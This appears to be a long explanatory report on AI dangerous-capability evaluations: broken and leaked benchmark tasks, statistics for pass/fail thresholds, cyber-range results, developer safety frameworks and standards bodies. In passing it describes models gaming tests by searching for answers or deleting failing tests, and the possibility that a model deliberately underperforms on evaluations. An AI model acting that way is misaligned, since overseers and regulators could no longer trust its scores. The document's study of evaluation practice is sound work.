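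A change in the scoring rule can hide progress. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test measures whether models can find the problem in a laboratory procedure. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes how OpenAI used a version with a single correct choice, on which its o3 model and the older o1 both scored 59%. When SecureBio later ran its recommended version, in which a model has to select every correct choice, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI had also used a slightly different set of questions, so the format may not explain the whole change.

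If a model grades the test, the specification should include the model's name and its grading instructions, and people should check a sample of its grades. The specification also has to define cheating, because models can score without solving the task, such as by searching for the answer online or deleting a test that their program fails.

Without a human baseline, it is hard to tell whether a score of 40% is alarming. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's chemical and biological scores only with those of other Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison was uneven on the virology test, where the experts had to select every correct choice but the model had to select only one.

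A human baseline also depends on whose results are included. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and says that humans can solve all of its games. OpenAI estimated that the average tester scored 48%. Both claims can be true because ARC Prize scores efficiency against the median number of moves among people who completed a level, which excludes those who gave up.

Finally, the report has to include enough detail for someone else to find a mistake. The Network asks evaluators to keep the model's inputs and outputs, the grader's logs, the exact version of the test software and every setting. A reader cannot tell from an average score alone that a model failed 20 tasks because it put its answers in the wrong format.

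### Broken tasks and leaked answers

Two testers can follow the same specification and both get the wrong score if the tasks are faulty. SWE-bench Verified gives a model a description of a problem in a real software project and checks the model's fix by running tests from that project. Engineers screened all 500 problems before OpenAI published the set in 2024, and OpenAI used it to track coding ability under its Preparedness Framework.

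OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description left open. One test required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a working fix that used any other name failed. Another 18.8% had tests for features that nobody had asked for, and 5.1% had other faults.

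OpenAI deliberately examined problems that models found hard, so the 59.4% error rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the full set. If no honest solution could pass them, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, and the leading model had already reached 80.9%.

But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning included memorised information from the project's release notes, which named a setting that the tests required but the problem description omitted. OpenAI then probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Memorised answers overstate a model's capability, but not necessarily by as much as faulty tests understate it.

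OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, which then went through two reviews. In one review, AI agents examined the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final judgement, classing 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and 249 were judged broken (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both could have missed faults there.

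Models had reached a pass rate of 80.3% on these tasks (587 of 731). Even on the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 were sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some tests accepted incomplete fixes. Copying may also have contributed. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

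### When testers agree on the wrong thing

The most direct way to check a specification is to have a second team carry it out. The Center for AI Safety did this in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, reproducing the scores OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. It also documented its hardware, since hardware can affect the results of coding tests.

The American and British government institutes have also carried out joint testing before a model's release, according to NIST. How much a joint test reveals about a specification depends on how the teams divide the work. If they share a harness and settings, their scores may agree even though the written instructions are incomplete. If each team builds its own set-up from the same document, any gap between their scores points to something the document doesn't specify.

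Matching scores do not prove that a test is good. CAIS could reproduce OpenAI's numbers on a benchmark in which about 30% of the tasks were broken. A test also needs construct validity, meaning that it measures what it claims to measure. A quiz about hacking terms might give identical results in every laboratory but poorly predict whether a model can break into a network.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* to find out how well researchers deal with this. They filtered 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 by keyword and with the help of a model, then had 29 experts read those that remained. For each benchmark, the experts recorded what it was said to measure, its tasks, its scoring method and the conclusions in its paper.

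About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has no agreed meaning, so two tests of it may measure different things. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and about 12% took all their questions from readily available data. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

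Test questions chosen for convenience can mislead in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators and therefore uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A high score would not show that a model can handle larger numbers. Similarly, practice networks built for teaching students might contain only well-known flaws, so a model could take over every network without being able to find a new flaw.

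The review also involved judgement. When two experts coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The sample consists of academic papers, so it provides little direct evidence about developers' private safety tests. Still, those papers had passed peer review, unlike unpublished tests.

One way to check construct validity is to see whether a test's scores correlate with scores on tests of similar abilities but not with scores on tests of unrelated ones. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies this check to 56 benchmarks. For a dangerous capability, the most convincing evidence would be that the test predicts real harm, but as the biological case showed, there may be almost no incidents to check its predictions against.

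### What NIST and STREAM ask for

In the United States, the main guidance on these questions is NIST's voluntary AI 800 series. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft of AI 800-2 in January 2026. The draft, aimed at technical staff, covers how to choose objectives and benchmarks, run the test, and analyze and report the results. The International Network based its own guide on it. NIST has since turned to studies of how much a model helps people, and in November it asked for public comments on a draft in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

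AI 800-3, NIST's February 2026 publication on statistics, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider range of similar questions, which NIST calls generalized accuracy. If the model in the intrusion example completed the same 15 of 100 tasks every time, its accuracy on those tasks would be 15%, with no uncertainty. The range of 9% to 23% applies to its accuracy on intrusions in general, and repeating the same tasks would not narrow it.

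A standard has to say whether its threshold refers to accuracy on the benchmark's own questions or on the wider range of tasks they represent. Two models can differ significantly on a fixed set of questions while the evidence is too weak to show that they differ more generally. For a safety threshold, accuracy on the wider range of tasks is usually the relevant measure, because attackers aren't limited to the tasks in the benchmark.

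NIST also proposes a statistical model that estimates both the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model. When NIST tested this method on 22 AI models and three benchmarks, it often produced narrower uncertainty ranges, but it requires more assumptions. On one science benchmark, the difficulty that human writers assigned to questions had little relation to how hard the AI models found them. If a threshold relies on experts to label tasks as easy or hard, those labels may therefore be a poor guide to which tasks a model will complete first.

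STREAM is a standard for what developers publish about chemical and biological tests. McCaslin and colleagues developed it with comments from 23 experts in government, industry, universities and civil society. It has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Examples of what a report should include |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The threat the test concerns, the scores that would rule a capability in or out, and a sample question |
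| Test construction | The number and format of the questions, and how the graders worked |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards that were on, and the methods used to bring out its ability |
| Performance | Average or maximum scores, uncertainty and the number of runs |
| Baseline | Human scores and how the testers recruited the people, or a reason for leaving them out |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what evidence would have overturned it, and the time allowed for review before release |

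A report earns one point for meeting a criterion and half a point for meeting it partly. To get full credit for interpreting a score, the developer has to say whether it chose the cut-off before or after running the test. In the paper's example, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that its model lacks expert-level laboratory skills. A higher score would call for more tests, but would not prove that the model has those skills.

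Reed and colleagues, who also worked on STREAM, applied it to reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published in the spring of 2025, before the standard existed. The best-documented test in each company's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for OpenAI, 11 of 23 for Anthropic and 5 of 19 for Google DeepMind. No report included a sample question, gave full details of elicitation or specified what evidence would have overturned its conclusion. Many of the gaps would be easy to fill, since for 16 of the 23 criteria in the comparison at least one company had already done some of what STREAM requires.

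McCaslin and colleagues state that a report can comply with STREAM while describing a badly flawed evaluation, as long as readers have enough information to see the flaws. A perfect score would therefore not mean that a model is safe. STREAM is a process standard in this respect, and a regulator would still need to decide what score is acceptable.

### Secret questions or public ones

STREAM's request for a sample question conflicts with the wish to keep tests secret. The questions in a held-out test stay secret so that nobody can train a model on them. This guards against the memorised answers that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. NIST has started a programme that also tests models on data they have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. In biology, secrecy also matters because the questions themselves could help someone make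 a weapon.

Keeping test questions secret also makes bad ones harder to find. OpenAI and an individual with no connection to SWE-bench Pro could both audit the benchmark because they could read its 731 public tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, the individual's post on the forum LessWrong, covered the whole public set and judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. The benchmark's maintainers did not reply when told of the problem, but anyone could read the same tasks and check that judgment. If a held-out test had as many broken tasks, outsiders might never find out.

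Readers may not know what a secret test covers. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Reed and colleagues point out that readers couldn't tell whether the questions asked the model to recall facts or to reason and plan, which would indicate quite different levels of danger.

The case for held-out questions is stronger when a threshold triggers legal duties, because developers would have more to gain from training on public ones. Someone independent of the developer would need to inspect the held-out questions. STREAM allows a version of this, in which a developer withholds sensitive details from the public, shows them to an outside body such as a government institute, and publishes that body's statement about them. Publishing one sample question, with dangerous details removed, can give readers some idea of the test's difficulty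 without revealing the other questions.

Even held-out questions don't stay secret forever. When testers run a model on the developer's servers, the developer could in principle keep the questions. The test's owner would have to write new questions regularly and check that they were as hard as the old ones. It could then publish the retired questions that were safe to release, which would let outsiders look for faults in past results, though not in the test currently in use.

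## Deciding pass or fail from the test results

Suppose two testers follow the same specification, the tasks are sound, and both report that a model broke into a practice network in 3 of 10 attempts. They could still disagree on whether the model should be held back, because ten attempts leave the true success rate uncertain and someone has to decide whether it would be worse to hold back a safe model or release a dangerous one.

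### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can clear a dangerous model, which exposes the public to attacks, or hold back a safe one, which harms the developer and its customers. In cybersecurity, holding back a safe model also harms defenders, who use the same models to find flaws before attackers do.

Suppose the regulator considers a model dangerous if it would complete the attack in 20% of attempts, and safe if it would do so in 5%. Both figures are arbitrary. The table shows how often three possible rules would pass the dangerous model or fail the safe one after ten attempts.

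| Hold the model back if it completes | Chance of clearing the dangerous model | Chance of holding back the safe model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more of 10 | 11% | 40% |
| 2 or more of 10 | 38% | 9% |
| 3 or more of 10 | 68% | 1% |

None of these rules keeps both chances of error low. With 50 attempts and a cut-off of six completions, they would fall to about 5% and 4%, but the regulator would still have to decide how to divide the remaining error between them.

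A statistician can fill in the table, but the choice of rule depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other. If clearing a dangerous model does 20 times as much harm as holding back a safe one, the regulator should hold a model back whenever the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. The figure of 20 is a policy judgement that no test can supply, and a developer with a product to sell will probably choose a lower figure than the people whose networks are at risk.

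### Three completions in ten attempts

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network behind the results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking all of it over, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. According to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the network has about 20 machines in four sections, and each attempt is limited to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

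In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the model had completed it in 6 of 10. UK AISI counted 3 successes in 10 attempts for GPT-5.5, one more than in the comparison by Anterola and colleagues.

With 3 completions in 10, the 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 7%, the chance of 3 or more completions would be about 1 in 40, as would the chance of 3 or fewer if the true rate were 65%. With 6 completions in 10, the interval runs from about 26% to 88%.

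Both versions of Mythos Preview would exceed the invented standard's 20% threshold because the standard uses the upper end of the interval. If it used the lower end, only the newer version would exceed the threshold.

The results are also too few to show that the newer version is better at this attack. If both versions had the same true success rate and completed nine of the 20 attempts between them, a gap of three or more would arise by chance about 37% of the time. Other evidence suggests an improvement, because the newer version also completed a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, that no model had completed before. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* attributes some of the disagreement over whether Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5 to people relying on tests of different versions. This is another reason to specify the exact version, since a developer could otherwise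 test one checkpoint and release a stronger one.

Counting only completed attacks also discards useful information. In UK AISI's April tests, Mythos Preview got through 22 of the 32 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 got through 16, although Opus 4.6 never finished. But a step count doesn't show why a model got stuck. In Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment, the older Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure was little evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

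A regulator could reasonably conclude from the three completions that Mythos Preview can sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network once someone has given it access. UK AISI concluded much the same. The regulator could not conclude that the model would succeed against 30% of real companies, or even 7%, because The Last Ones had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The interval accounts only for chance variation across the ten attempts.

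### How many failures show that a model is safe

A single success proves that a model can carry out the attack, but failures can only limit how high its success rate might be. If the true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the upper limit on the success rate at 95% confidence. For ten failures, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%, so a model that failed all ten attempts could still succeed about a quarter of the time.

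To show that the success rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 runs with no successes. The costs below use UK AISI's figure of about $85 for a full run of The Last Ones with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

| Attempts, all failures | Highest success rate still open | Cost at $85 per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | $850 |
| 30 | 9.5% | $2,550 |
| 59 | 5% | $5,015 |
| 100 | 3% | $8,500 |
| 299 | 1% | $25,415 |
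| 2,995 | 0.1% | $254,575 |

A large developer could easily afford 299 attempts at this price. But a 1% success rate may not be low enough. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success, although a real company might notice the failed attempts. The 100 attempts would cost about $8,500 at the same price.

The tester also has to fix the number of attempts, or the rule for stopping, in advance. If the model succeeds once, the tester needs 473 attempts to show a rate below 1%. A tester who keeps checking the results and stops as soon as they look good enough will clear dangerous models more than 5% of the time. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a tool that ends testing early under preset rules, once the estimates are precise enough or have stopped changing. In trials on public benchmarks, it cut the number of planned runs by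 57% to 97%. But it requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, because a single rare success may be what the testers are looking for.

### When the attempts are not independent

The figure of 299 applies only if the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. A problem that affects every attempt violates this condition. For example, if the harness deletes the model's notes after each command, 299 failures may provide no more evidence than one.

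A model may fail a test only because it ran out of tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with computing budgets often ten to a thousand times larger than usual. Scores rose substantially on several benchmarks, including those for cybersecurity, and newer models reached higher scores at large budgets. When UK AISI limited GPT-5.5 to 2.5 million tokens per task, the model fell short on one of the six longest tasks in a set of shorter cyber tests. Without the limit, it solved that task on every attempt.

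The token budget is a problem on The Last Ones too, because Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the 100-million-token limit. A standard could count failures as evidence of safety only if testers had shown that a larger budget no longer helped. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results across a range of budgets, which would let readers check this.

Attempts on the same network can also be correlated. Suppose a tester runs ten attempts on each of 30 networks, and all 300 fail. If a model tends to succeed or fail consistently on a given network, those attempts provide less information than 300 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5 between attempts on the same network, a standard correction from survey statistics reduces them to the equivalent of about 55 independent attempts, and the highest success rate the results can't rule out rises from 1% to about 5%. The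 tester can't estimate the correlation when every attempt fails, so they have to assume a figure.

An error in the set-up can also make every attempt easier. In December 2026, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported results from a harder simulated network, which had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 attempts. By the same calculation, this puts the true success rate above about 78% at 95% confidence. But a configuration error had given the models more access to internal systems than UK AISI intended. The 78% applies to an attacker with that extra access, and more attempts on the same faulty network would not have corrected the error this introduced.

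GPT-6 Astra completed 11 attempts, and an infrastructure problem cut the twelfth short. The lower limit on its success rate is about 76% if testers leave out the interrupted attempt and about 66% if they count it as a failure. A decision rule should specify in advance how to treat such attempts, because a developer would prefer the option that keeps its model under the threshold.

### A safety margin for the next model

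A pass applies to the model tested, and a stronger one may arrive before the next test. The threshold therefore has to be lower than the level the regulator considers dangerous, and the gap between the two is the safety margin.

Cyber tests often measure a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete, counted in the hours a human expert would need. If this length doubles every four months, which is close to recent estimates, and the regulator tests models every six months, it would grow by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, between tests. If the dangerous level is a 20-hour task, the regulator should therefore require extra safeguards once a model can complete tasks of about 7 hours (20 ÷ 2.8).

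The margin must also cover response time. If analysing the results and installing safeguards takes another month, the factor rises to about 3.4. Testing every two months would reduce the factor to 1.4, not counting response time. An outdated estimate of progress can make the margin too small. For example, UK AISI's November 2025 estimate of an eight-month doubling time gives a factor of only 1.7 over six months.

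Even a current estimate describes only the average pace. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that UK AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that the institute spent five months building the network and that a model solved it on its first use.

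Zero Energy also shows why a margin can't rely on the completion rate alone. GPT-5.6 Sol never completed the attack, while the two Astra models completed it every time they ran to the end. Multiplying Sol's score of zero by 2.8 still gives zero, so the margin would have given no warning. A margin needs a metric that rises earlier, such as the number of steps completed or the length of simpler tasks.

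Even then, the warning may come too late. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that nobody can predict the size of the gap between an early warning sign and the dangerous capability, so the two may appear in the same model.

### Three decision rules

A fixed cut-off is a set number that the score is compared with. For example, a duty might begin if a model completes at least 2 of 10 attempts. An outsider with the logs can check the decision by counting the completions, but the logs don't show whether 2 is the right cut-off.

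A cut-off can also encourage weak testing. Anterola and colleagues' proposed rule amounts to a cut-off of one completion. A model with a true success rate of 5% has a 60% chance of recording no completions in ten attempts, but less than a 1% chance of recording none in 100. A developer that wants to stay under the cut-off therefore has an incentive to run as few attempts as the rule allows.

A "cannot rule out" rule reverses the burden of proof, so the duty applies unless the evidence excludes the capability. OpenAI has used the phrase about one of its own models, but the rule can also be numerical, as in the invented standard. If a developer has to rule out a success rate of 20%, ten attempts with no successes aren't enough, because they don't exclude rates up to 26%. Fourteen would be enough. This gives the developer a reason to test more, though it may still choose a small computing budget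 that makes failures likely.

An outsider can check this rule as easily as a cut-off if it states the rate, the confidence level and the budget. If a developer says only that it "cannot rule out" a capability, outsiders cannot tell what evidence would have changed its mind. The rule also holds back more models that are safe, especially when attempts are expensive and the developer can run only a few.

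With expert judgement, a panel considers several tests together. UK AISI warns against reading any single benchmark result as a precise measure of capability, and experts can consider details that a formula would miss. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many such details for Zero Energy. The network was easier to attack than many real targets because it was small, had no security staff responding, and ran with one of Windows' main protections switched off. However, a larger budget or a human directing the model might have improved its results. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but did not treat it as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

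Another panel could weigh the same details differently. An outsider can check who the experts were, what they saw and whether they gave reasons, but can't reproduce their judgement. UK AISI's mistaken prediction about Zero Energy suggests a partial remedy, which is for experts to record forecasts before each test so that outsiders can see how often they are right.

| Rule | Decision after 0 of 10 | Decision after 3 of 10 | What an outsider can check |
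|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cut-off of 2 completions | No duty | Duty applies | The number of completions |
| Cannot rule out a 20% success rate | Duty applies | Duty applies | The calculation, the number of attempts and the budget |
| Expert judgement over several tests | Depends on the other evidence | Depends on the other evidence | The panel's members, evidence and reasons, and any record of forecasts |

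A standard could combine these rules by using a numerical rule to set the minimum safeguards and allowing experts to add safeguards but not remove them. The experts could then respond to a danger that the test missed, but a developer couldn't use a favourable panel to avoid a duty that the numerical rule imposed.

### Stating the assumptions

All three rules depend on assumptions that a score doesn't reveal. *Declare and Justify*, by Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that regulators should require developers to list these assumptions and justify them. Independent experts would review the justifications, and the developer would publish them unless doing so would help attackers. Three of the assumptions it identifies apply when a developer cites a model's failure on The Last Ones as evidence of safety.

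| Assumption | What it would mean here | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The testers have considered every relevant threat | The simulated attack covers the routes that matter | On Zero Energy, models found ways in that UK AISI had not planted |
| A model that fails the test can't do the real thing | Every real attack needs the skills that the 32 steps require | A real network may lack the obstacle that stopped the model |
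| The testers brought out the model's full ability | A larger budget or better tools would make no difference | Mythos Preview was still improving near the token limit |

Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify such assumptions when the danger is human misuse, because testers can get more access than an ordinary attacker has, such as a version of the model without safety training. Justifying them is harder when the danger is an AI system acting on its own, because the system might find a method that no tester considered or deliberately do badly on the test. Nobody yet knows how to justify the claim that testers have found the true limit of such a system's abilities.

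The proposal would halt development if a test revealed unacceptable danger, or if the developer couldn't adequately justify its assumptions. For high-risk systems, reviewers would have to judge that the assumptions held with very high probability. But according to the paper, many of the assumptions can't currently be well justified. Taken literally, the proposal would therefore stop much of frontier development regardless of the test scores. Supporters may accept this because the possible harm is catastrophic. Others will regard it as a ban that a regulator should defend openly rather than introduce through a rule about testing.

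The disclosure requirement is useful even without the halt. Developers could work from a template that UK AISI published in 2024 for arguing that a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities. Reviewers would still have to use judgement, but on narrower questions than whether a model is safe. For example, if a developer claims that 100 million tokens are enough, a reviewer can ask for results at 50 million and 200 million and see whether the model is still improving.

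## Standards written by developers, industry groups and standards bodies

A reviewer can ask a developer to rerun a test with 200 million tokens, but the developer has to comply only if a written rule requires it. For frontier models, most of these rules are in the developers' own safety frameworks.

### How a developer writes its framework

Companies began publishing frameworks in September 2023, after METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, introduced the idea. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more have since made the same promise. A company's staff write its framework and its leaders approve it. No outside body has to agree before the framework takes effect.

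At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models (accounts of how a model could lead to severe harm) behind each threshold and advises on whether a model's safeguards are good enough. Under the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the chief executive or a delegate then makes the decision, and the board can reverse it. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company has since rewritten, the chief executive and an officer in charge of the policy proposed changes to it. The board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent group that chooses some of the directors. Staff could report breaches anonymously.

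Directors and employees therefore have some means of objecting, but people whose hospital or bank might be attacked can only criticise the published text. The company has no duty to reply to them or to delay a change while it considers their criticism.

### What twelve frameworks contain

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records which of nine elements appear in each of the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025.

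| Element | Frameworks that include it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Security for model weights (the files that make up a trained model) | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
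| Full elicitation during tests | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Accountability | 12 | None |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 | None |

Six companies have all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a technology group based in Abu Dhabi. Cohere, a Canadian developer, has four.

Most of the capability thresholds are qualitative. Microsoft says it chose this kind for flexibility while the understanding of AI risk is still developing. METR identifies xAI and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, as the two companies that rely heavily on benchmark scores. But neither commits to full elicitation, so a model could score below a threshold because the testers did not try very hard to bring out its capabilities. xAI also describes its quantitative thresholds as ones it "may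 utilize".

A count like METR's shows how widely companies have adopted an idea but not how demanding each commitment is, because a firm promise to stop development counts the same as a heavily qualified one.

### Scoring the frameworks against other industries

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the companies' commitments more closely in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The team works at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management. They scored each of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria and, for each score, published the passage they relied on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

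The criteria adapt practices from aviation, nuclear power, finance and other high-risk industries. A company should first state its risk tolerance, the greatest probability and severity of harm it will accept. It should then set thresholds in pairs, so that when a model reaches a given level of capability, the safeguards must reach a given level of effectiveness. If they can't, the company should pause development or deployment until they can. The invented intrusion standard has the same structure.

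Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54% if it matched the highest scorer on each criterion. They call this the peer ceiling.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards and monitoring) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
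| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies can borrow from other industries without waiting for new science. Risk analysis, which includes setting the thresholds, has the lowest ceiling. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Their thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition, numerical or descriptive.

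The scores also reveal weaknesses that METR's counts do not. All twelve frameworks have something on accountability, but seven of the companies scored zero for involving internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Only Anthropic described such a post in detail. Eight frameworks contain conditions for halting development, but Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant steps like a pause. It is often unclear who makes the final decision or who could veto it. An outsider would struggle to show that a company had broken such a commitment.

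California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. The fine also gives companies a reason to promise less, because vague commitments are harder to break than precise ones.

Some companies have weakened their commitments without a clear justification, according to the same assessment. A company can have good reasons for a change, such as finding that a test measured the wrong thing. But unless it publishes a log of its changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell whether a change was justified.

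These percentages measure what companies wrote down, and a company may do more or less than its framework promises. Another team might have scored some criteria differently. SaferAI also helped design the criteria, since they follow an earlier proposal by Campos and colleagues, and Campos co-wrote the assessment. The assessment acknowledges that practices from industries with decades of experience are a demanding standard for such a young field. The 54% ceiling is harder to dismiss, because each commitment it includes has already been made by at least one AI company.

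### Shared practice at the Frontier Model Forum

An industry group could collect the best commitments from several companies, and the Frontier Model Forum does some of this work. It has published an account of the elements that safety frameworks have in common, a taxonomy of evaluations, and reports on capability assessments and biological thresholds. These documents, on which outsiders have no vote, describe what member companies do, where they agree and what they have yet to settle.

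None of the three documents on testing and thresholds sets a numerical pass mark. The biological report comes closest, but it leaves the key judgements to each company, so two members can follow the Forum's shared practice and reach different conclusions about the same model.

If companies use the same names for tests and report the same details, outsiders can at least compare results, and a regulator can build on that shared work when it later writes a threshold. But the Forum publishes descriptions and recommendations, and it can't punish a member for ignoring them.

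OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have discussed a standards body with more authority. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that the three companies were working on it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American brokers. Two weeks later, Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relayed a report by The Information that called the planned body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

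FINRA can fine brokers and bar them from the industry because federal law requires most firms that trade with the public to belong to it, and because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises its rules. If an AI authority copied FINRA's rulebook and committees but lacked compulsory membership and government supervision, a company that disliked a ruling could leave.

### How a formal standards body writes a standard

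Formal standards bodies are open to more people and take much longer. The main international committee for AI is SC 42, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set up in 2017 under their joint committee on information technology, JTC 1. Its members are national standards bodies, such as the British Standards Institution. Companies send experts through those bodies, and universities and consumer groups can do the same if they have the time.

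A standard starts as a proposal, usually from a national body, that outlines what the standard would cover. The committee's members vote on whether to take it up, and enough of them have to promise experts to do the work. Those experts form a working group and write a draft. The wider committee comments on the draft, and the group revises it until it has consensus. Under ISO's definition, a draft has consensus when no important interest still firmly opposes a substantial part of it, even if some members disagree.

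The draft then goes to national bodies, which have twelve weeks to vote and comment. It passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's participating members who vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. For example, if the only voters are 30 participating members, and 21 vote for and 9 against, the draft clears the two-thirds threshold but fails because 30% of the votes are against it. A sizeable minority can therefore block a standard, which makes it harder for a few countries to control the text but pushes it towards wording that nearly everyone can accept. If the working group makes technical changes after the ballot, the national bodies vote again on the final text. ISO and IEC then publish the standard, sell copies of it and review it at least every five years.

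ISO says a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. At the four-month doubling time used earlier, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would double nine times over those three years, a 512-fold increase. A threshold that experts chose at the start would probably be useless by publication, but instructions for running a test and reporting the result would stay useful much longer.

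Europe has its own committee, JTC 21, which the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC created in 2021. It follows a similar sequence of proposal, working group, public enquiry and vote, with votes weighted by country size. The important difference is that if the European Commission accepts a published standard and cites it in the Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the AI Act.

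In May 2023, the Commission asked for the full set of AI Act standards by the end of April 2025. JTC 21 missed the deadline. The first of the drafts, on quality management, went out for public enquiry in October 2025.

The committees' output so far includes several documents about testing, though none resembles a crash test for dangerous capabilities.

| Document | Stage reached | Subject |
|---|---|---|
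| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | Published 2022 | How to measure the performance of systems that sort things into categories |
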